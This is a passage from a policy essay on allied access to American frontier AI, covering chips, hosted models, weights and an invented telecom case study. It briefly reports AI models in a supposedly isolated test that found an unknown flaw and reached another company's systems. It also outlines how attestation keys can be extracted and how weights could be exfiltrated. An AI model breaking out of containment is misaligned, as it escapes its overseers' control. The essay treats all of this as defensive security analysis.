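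Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) argues that a state that controls a network's hub can monitor others or cut them off. This helps explain why Washington might still expect allies to comply with a demand to choose. One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

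Advanced chips and hosted models both depend on a hub, a handful of companies under one government's laws. Downloaded Chinese weights don't, because a ministry can run a copy on its own server, which is a large part of their appeal to a hedging state. Each time a country uses its control of a hub, it risks giving others a reason to build around it. When India signed the Pax Silica declaration, Helberg presented it as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He presumably meant dependency on China, but the draft letter relied on other countries' dependency on the United States.

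### When a demand to choose works

A simple rule can show what a partner has to weigh. Let V be the value of access to the supplier's technology and p the chance that access lasts. Let q be the chance that the supplier carries out its threat if the partner refuses to leave the rival, and C the full cost of leaving, including lost benefits.

A partner that complies can expect p × V, minus C. A partner that refuses keeps its access only if the threat turns out to be empty, so it can expect (1 − q) × p × V. Subtracting the second amount from the first shows that complying is better when:

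p × q × V > C

Suppose that V is 10 and C is 5. These numbers and the chances in the table are invented and don't describe any real country.

| Chance that access lasts (p) | Chance that the supplier carries out its threat (q) | p × q × V | Partner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | Comply |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | Refuse |

In the middle row the partner refuses because it doubts the threat. In the bottom row it believes the threat as firmly as in the top row, but it doubts that the supplier would keep its side of the bargain, so it also refuses. With these values, no threat can work once p falls to 0.5, because the partner would lose no more from being punished, even if punishment were certain, than from complying.

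The June 2026 order is evidence about p, because it cut off countries that had done nothing wrong and the Commerce Department can repeat it. A supplier that wants its partners to take q seriously can cut one of them off as an example, but if it does so suddenly or keeps its reasons secret, the others will learn that their own access is less safe too, and p will fall as q rises.

Kazakhstan's choice looks sensible by this rule. The threat was an unsent, or at least unconfirmed, draft from a country that buys Kazakh uranium, while leaving WAICO would offend a neighbour that is also one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners. For G42, the Emirati company, nearly every consideration favoured accepting the American demand. It could sell its Chinese holdings and replace its servers at a bearable cost, it badly wanted Nvidia's chips, and the United States could plainly refuse to license them.

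The rule assumes p is the same whether or not the partner complies, but a loyal partner may get better treatment. It also ignores that a partner that has left the rival is in a weaker position to resist the supplier's next demand, as the Hudson Institute argues, and that the supplier may well make one. The choice is rarely all or nothing. The Emirates, for example, gave up Huawei in G42's buildings but kept it in the phone network. Governments also care about pride and elections, and a state may be unwilling to rely on an average outcome when its hospitals or armed forces are at stake. Turkey kept its Russian missiles for seven years after the United States had fully carried out its threat.

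### For and against exclusive membership

A supplier has decent reasons to want its partners to choose one side. The November declaration proposed five working groups, one of them on technology security. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against unauthorised transfer and misuse. To be useful, such a group would need to discuss which smugglers its members suspect and how they hope to catch them. A member that also negotiates AI policy in Shanghai could pass some of this on, willingly or under pressure.

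Fairness to the other members matters too. Excluding Huawei was costly for Britain and Australia, and they may wonder why they did it if a country can get the same chips while signing billions of dollars' worth of Chinese deals. Another argument for demanding a choice now is that Huawei can't yet make enough AI chips to supply foreign customers on a large scale, so American leverage over hardware is probably greater than it will be in five years.

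The main argument against demands of this kind is that they push partners towards Chinese or domestic systems. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin" after the June order. Emily Weinstein, formerly of the Commerce Department, feared a "Huawei model on steroids", in which countries come to rely on cheap Chinese models and the accompanying infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment expects American technology to face competition in India from home-grown systems. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners, and that it was too early to tell what the order would mean.

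Khan, Weinstein and Sharaf spoke in June, before the letter leaked, so their evidence is mostly about unreliable access, not exclusive membership. Price was also drawing developers to Chinese models long before either became an issue. The objection is still a good one for models, because a developer can switch models in an afternoon and no letter from the State Department will stop a download. It is weaker for chips, because a partner that gives up Nvidia may find no alternative.

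The draft letter's main weakness is that coalition membership is a poor guide to risk. The Emirates are in good standing in Pax Silica even though a Huawei network covers the country. Kazakhstan's offence was joining WAICO, whose known terms give China no access to anything American. Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would endanger cooperation on uranium and other minerals, where Chinese influence over AI hardly matters. Kazakhstan could also leave WAICO and still connect the Nvidia chips at Ekibastuz with Huawei switches.

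## Setting conditions for a partner with rival technology

Kazakhstan could leave WAICO without removing any of its Huawei switches, so a supplier worried about the switches has to set conditions on the AI system itself: which machines may connect to it, who may log in and what they may do with the results. Governments have long set such conditions for aircraft, telephone networks and secret reports. AI resembles each of these in some respects, and a supplier that copies the conditions from the wrong one will demand expensive changes that protect very little.

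### What carries over from the older cases

A comparison should give AI two columns, because a partner that pays to query a model is in a very different position from one that holds the model's weights.

| | Fighter aircraft | 5G network | Intelligence | Hosted AI model | AI weights on the partner's premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the secret sits | In the aircraft's shape, coatings and software | In the traffic that users send | In the report and the source behind it | On the provider's servers | On the partner's disks |
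| What a rival nearby can observe | Radar echoes on every flight | Any traffic that users haven't encrypted | Whatever a reader lets slip | The timing and volume of use | Little from outside, everything from inside |
| Whether the supplier can revoke access | Before delivery; afterwards only parts and updates | Slowly, by replacing equipment over years | For future reports only | Within hours | For new versions only |
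| Whether the partner can keep systems apart | Hardly, because they share the same sky | Partly, by keeping the rival out of the core | Yes, with separate channels and vetted readers | Mostly, with separate devices and logins | Only at great expense |
| What substitutes exist | A few other jets, after years of waiting | Two other large suppliers | Often none | Other American models, or weaker open-weight ones | Open-weight models some months behind |

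A rival can learn more about how to detect an F-35 each time the jet flies past a good enough radar. Rival equipment in a partner's country doesn't expose a hosted model's weights in this way, because the weights never cross the partner's network. Its presence alone therefore shouldn't disqualify the partner from hosted AI. Conditions should restrict whatever creates the danger. Congress banned possession of the S-400, although the danger lay in using it, so Turkey got no credit for leaving its batteries in storage. An AI supplier should give credit to a partner that keeps a Chinese system but disconnects it from the American one.

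A company that buys Huawei's 5G base stations has to run Huawei's software on them. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out that AI chips, by contrast, are general-purpose and will run anyone's model. The article is responding to Michael Kratsios, who had cited Huawei's success in 5G to defend exporting the whole American AI stack. Dean Ball, the main staff author of Executive Order 14320, has conceded that American taxpayers could help pay for data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models.

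Treating the layers separately also helps partners. A ministry can delete a Chinese model and keep the same chips, and a company with Huawei masts can use an American model that doesn't depend on them. Demanding that partners remove all Chinese technology made some sense for 5G, but for AI most of the effort would go into removing equipment that doesn't matter. The layers aren't completely independent, since Nvidia's chips work best with Nvidia's programming tools and Huawei's Ascend chips need Huawei's, but this ties a customer to a chipmaker rather than to any developer's model.

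Britain's experience with Huawei applies to hosted AI models in one respect. British engineers could inspect one version of a product but then had to trust the maker's next update. Users of a hosted model are always in that position, though here the maker is American. A partner that asks for notice before the model changes wants much the same thing Britain wanted from Huawei.

Intelligence sharing is the closest match to sharing frontier AI, because the owner can choose how much to share and can withdraw one item without ending the relationship. But an agency knows what is in a report it sends, while an AI company doesn't know what a customer will ask its model next week. A customer who collects enough answers can also use them to train another model. Intelligence partners also trade with each other, as Britain could with its intercepts in 1946, but few of America's allies now have a frontier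 model to offer in return.

### Security tools and what defeats them

Encryption lets a partner use a network it doesn't trust. The user's laptop and the provider's server agree on a key that the equipment between them never holds, so a Huawei base station carries data it can't read. The NSA lets American agencies send classified material over untrusted networks if two independent layers of encryption protect it. The network's operator can still see who is connected, when, and how much they send. Chatbots usually deliver an answer a few words at a time, and in November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that the size and timing of those encrypted pieces could often reveal the subject of a conversation. Several providers now add random padding to hide the pattern. Encryption doesn't help if the rival switches the network off, or if it controls the laptop, where the text is unencrypted.

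A separate data centre, with its own machines, staff and outside connection, addresses some of the risks that encryption leaves. It costs far more, and the separation tends to weaken as administrators reuse passwords or plug the same maintenance laptop into both systems. It also leaves the partner just as dependent on the supplier. Australia's government, for example, is buying a A$2 billion cloud for its Top Secret material, which Amazon will run and which is due to open in 2027. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, notes that Australia has no alternative platform at that level of secrecy, and that American law still applies to an American operator in Australia.

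If a lab puts its model on machines it doesn't own, it can require the hardware to attest to the software it is running. At start-up, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The lab compares this fingerprint with that of the version it approved, and sends the key that unlocks the weights only if they match. If somebody has altered the software to copy the weights out, the fingerprints won't match and the weights stay locked.

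A matching fingerprint proves that the approved software is running, but that software may have flaws. The method is also weak against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract signing keys from the latest protected processors, which would let a tampered machine pass the check. If a partner hosts the servers in its own building, the partner and any agent of the rival on its staff have enough time and privacy for such an attack.

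Labs and governments can grade the protection that model weights need. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five security levels. Sites at level one should stop amateurs, sites at level three should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and sites at level five should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. RAND thought that reaching the highest level would take help from national security agencies. The scale is useful because a supplier using it has to specify which attackers it wants to stop, and a partner can hardly promise to keep out Chinese intelligence if the lab itself can't.

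The remaining tools concern people. Identity checks establish who opened an account but not who is using it, a gap that Chinese developers allegedly exploited for distillation. Usage monitoring catches some of this misuse, but the lab then has to read or at least scan the partner's confidential questions.

A ban on onward transfer works like the third-party rule for intelligence. The lab can rarely detect a breach, but the ban gives it clear grounds to act when it does. Audits show only whether a partner was keeping its promises on the day of the audit. Incident reports can cover some of the time between audits, but a partner that expects to lose access for reporting a break-in will be slow to report it. The lab should therefore promise that a prompt report won't by itself count against the partner.

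### A telephone company with Huawei masts

Suppose Ostrel, an invented company, runs a mobile network in a small European country allied with the United States. Huawei made about 60 per cent of its base stations, and Ericsson supplied its core network. Ostrel's customer-service assistant uses an adapted copy of Alibaba's Qwen, hosted on the company's own servers. Ostrel has no Chinese shareholders.

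*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggests, as a sensible starting rule, that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability and potential for harm increase. The form of access also matters. The "Access–Risk Matrix" in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the security risks of giving outsiders access to closed models. Ostrel's three requests differ in both capability and form of access.

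Ostrel starts by asking for a general hosted model to help its staff write software and summarise contracts. Huawei might be able to tell from its base stations when employees use the model on their phones, but it can't read the encrypted text. Ostrel could give others access to the model by reselling its account, as any customer could. Huawei might shut down its masts, which would cut staff off from the model and all other online services unless the office has a fixed line. Political leverage over Ostrel hardly matters, because Beijing gains little by influencing who uses a product on public sale.

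The only unusual danger is that someone could hijack Ostrel's Qwen assistant, which takes messages from strangers all day, and use any login to the American model that the assistant can reach. The supplier should therefore require Ostrel to give accounts only to named staff, not resell access, and keep its logins out of the assistant's reach. It should set no conditions on the masts, because anyone in the country can buy the same model and use it over them, so making Ostrel replace them would protect nothing.

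A few months later, Ostrel asks for a restricted cyber model like Mythos to search its own systems for flaws. Its questions and the model's answers now add up to a guide to breaking into a national telephone network, which would be valuable to a rival even without the model. A rival might also obtain the model's capability through one corrupt or careless employee. If 15 people each sent the model 200 requests a day, they would collect 6,000 answers in two days, more than the roughly 5,000 that the Shanghai researchers selected to train their version of Qwen. A cap on volume that leaves the staff able to work won't prevent that, so the lab has to look at what they ask.

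The model might also do more than anyone intended. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated test, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a failure of containment, and an organisation can practise containment without owning a model. Ostrel's agents should work on copies of its systems where possible, using logins that expire and don't give access to the live network.

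If the model finds a flaw in a Huawei base station, Ostrel needs Huawei to fix it, but since 2021 Chinese rules have required manufacturers to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. Ostrel should therefore tell its own national cyber agency first, protect the network as well as it can, and only then tell Huawei. British engineers did the same with a serious flaw in 2019. Beijing might also pressure Ostrel to reveal what else the model had found, for example by slowing repairs, and the best protection is to limit how many people at Ostrel know.

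The conditions for the cyber model are much stricter. About 15 named employees, vetted by the national authorities, use dedicated computers with physical security keys, on a line that avoids Huawei equipment. The lab monitors their requests. Ostrel stores the findings encrypted on machines that no Huawei technician maintains, reports any breach within a day and reapplies after six months. A telephone company can afford all this. Ostrel still shouldn't have to remove its masts, because networks full of rival equipment most need a good search for flaws. Refusing access would leave Ostrel's weaknesses in place for China to find with its own tools.

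Finally, Ostrel asks for a copy of the weights to run in its own data centre. This changes the answer, because a theft could not be undone. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A closed model of that size, stored at one byte per parameter, would take up 2.8 terabytes, and a thief could copy it over an ordinary one-gigabit line in about six hours. Limiting the server's outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second would stretch that to 26 days and give the defenders time to notice. But the weights would also fit on a disk the size of a wallet, which an employee under pressure from a foreign intelligence service could carry out of the building. A rival's device in the data centre could be used to spy on the servers or disable them, and the building's owner could spend as long as needed attacking the attestation keys.

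The supplier should refuse to give model weights to a telephone company. SK Telecom's 2025 breach suggests that few such companies could defend weights against a determined state, even if they removed every Huawei product. The case is different for an army or intelligence service with an accredited site. Merchant notes that allies can already have closed weights physically transferred into classified environments, but calls the weights a depreciating asset because each new version needs a new transfer.

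Ostrel probably wants the weights so that it can keep customer data in the country and keep working if Washington cuts it off. The lab can keep the data in the country by serving the model from a data centre there, controlled by the lab or an American cloud company. Ostrel can keep an open-weight model in reserve in case it is cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a copy of the weights isn't enough without machines to run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3. But a much smaller model would be enough for many defensive jobs, such as sorting through logs and deciding which repairs are urgent.

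### Who knows enough to decide

A lab can look up a customer's owners in company registers, require security keys, see where connections come from and study the customer's requests to its models. It can't tell whether Chinese officials have put pressure on a director, and it has a commercial reason to assume that they haven't. Governments have agencies that investigate this, and they can set one rule for competing labs so that a cautious lab doesn't lose customers to a careless one. The judgement that a company is too exposed to Beijing should therefore come from a government that takes responsibility for it, not from a lab acting on a private request, as Anthropic did when it removed SK Telecom.

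The partner's government should also be involved, because it can vet Ostrel's staff and inspect its computer rooms under its own law without causing the resentment that American inspectors would. Washington would have to trust these checks, but it already does something similar with arms. Under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, American officials certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to their own, and Australia became eligible to trade defence items without individual licences. Merchant wants the same treatment for frontier models.

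A partner that accepts all these conditions should get firm commitments in return, starting with published criteria for access. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. Just Security points out that the order promises early access to "trusted partners" without defining them. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Roughly 100 organisations had access by August, but officials had not publicly explained how they chose them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that groups on the left and right wanted the review framework published. Large companies had read it, while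 open-source developers were mostly left out.

Officials may object that publishing the criteria would show adversaries how to get round them. A good reply, from De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), is that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. This works less well for ownership, since a rule that excludes companies with 50 per cent Chinese ownership will attract many with 49. But the government could at least publish which factors it considers. A useful rule might disregard Huawei masts if the applicant's access to the AI avoids them, and count business in China once it passes a stated share of the parent group's revenue. With such a rule, SK Telecom could have worked out for itself whether it had a problem.

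Advance notice of a revocation is harder to promise, because a supplier that sees a theft in progress has to act at once. But most revocations are less urgent. If a partner's ownership changes or officials revise their policy, giving a few months' notice does the supplier little harm. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum length for reviews of new models, after which the model goes on sale unless the government names the law that allows it to block the sale. A similar rule for existing customers could end an emergency suspension after a set time unless officials justify it in writing.

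De Mooy also asks for written reasons, a way to get restrictions lifted and an appeal to a different authority. Secret evidence makes appeals harder but doesn't rule them out. British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who can see evidence withheld from the person they represent. A foreign company on the US Entity List can ask a committee of several departments to remove it. No comparable process exists for a company that loses access to a hosted model.

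The lab and the partner share responsibility for keeping services running. When a lab withdraws a new model, it could leave customers the previous one and let tasks in progress finish. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries (the United States and China), to keep an open-weight fallback, and to practise switching over. A partner that followed this advice fully would use rival technology, as Ostrel does with the Qwen assistant that forms part of its backup. A supplier that wants allies to be resilient therefore can't treat every Chinese model as a sign of disloyalty.

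### Proposals for allied access

The plan in Chicago Policy Review would have Washington tell allies what determines the level of capability they receive, when it can restrict their access, and how it will protect them from sudden withdrawal. Allies with better access would accept common security standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on onward transfer. The exchange is fair, and Ostrel could meet every duty in it without changing any of its masts. The plan is less specific about who would decide that an ally had broken a promise, which is where an arrangement is most likely to break down.

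Merchant argues from the ally's side that Australia should get the same models as American users, without restrictions, through agreements with the American government, the labs and data-centre companies. In return, Australia would offer processed gallium, which chipmakers need, and land and power for training American models. She reasons that an agreement is "only as durable as the interest sustaining it". That fits the record so far, but the strategy suits Australia better than most countries, because Australia banned Huawei from 5G, hosts some of America's most sensitive intelligence equipment and has minerals to sell. A poorer ally with a Huawei network has much less to trade and would still need fair rules.

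Governments have begun to discuss such rules but have not agreed on any. At the G7 summit in June, officials talked with Howard Lutnick about widening access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). If countries qualify, every firm in a trusted country gets access, including badly run ones. If companies qualify, the test can measure actual security, but each firm has to negotiate with Washington alone. It would be better for countries to negotiate the procedure and for companies to meet the technical conditions. In August, interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries, including the United States, committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models" but gave no dates and named no models (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, 2026).

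The most practical objection is cost. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running open-weight or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than an Australian proposal for government "AI factories" at up to A$5 billion. Even so, they judge that a pound spent on basic cyber security almost certainly protects a poorer country better than one spent on training a model. Meeting the access conditions also costs money. A telephone company can afford 15 dedicated computers and a private line, but a regional hospital may not be able to, so its national cyber agency would need to run the searches for it.

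Some partners will accept technical conditions but not political ones. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that the EU looked forward to talks about access to Mythos but that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, of the Emirati foreign ministry, told Axios that trusted partners should help to shape the controls instead of having them imposed. That seems reasonable, because a partner that helped to write a rule can defend it at home and will know things about its own networks that Washington doesn't. Brookings likewise suggests working through the G7 and the international network of AI safety institutes.

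Political misuse is the most serious objection, because conditions that begin with security can grow to cover anything the supplier wants. Merchant points out that the United States tied its technology agreement with Britain to unrelated trade issues, which allowed it to suspend the deal as a punishment. Then in 2026 the administration asked developers not to show Britain's AI Security Institute their new models before release, although Britain had ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks at great expense and the institute was finding flaws in American models for free. The administration had reversed this by October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days after the Telegraph's report, outsiders still didn't know whether the unpublished framework stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments,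 according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

An agreement could reduce this danger by listing the only conditions a supplier may set, all concerning the shared system, so that a demand about tariffs would clearly break the agreement. A president could still ignore the list. An act of Congress would be more binding, but Turkey's case shows how hard such a law is to adjust when circumstances change. The act should therefore set the procedure and leave the technical conditions to officials.

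Some also argue that controls on models are futile and allies needn't worry about losing access. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the software spread anyway, and by 2000 it had largely given up. The White House framework leaves out open models, and Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that controls leak but reply that they fail slowly, and that an ally can suffer real harm in the months or years before they do. Leaks would also do little for a partner like Ostrel, because in July open-weight models still lagged on the cyber work it most needs.
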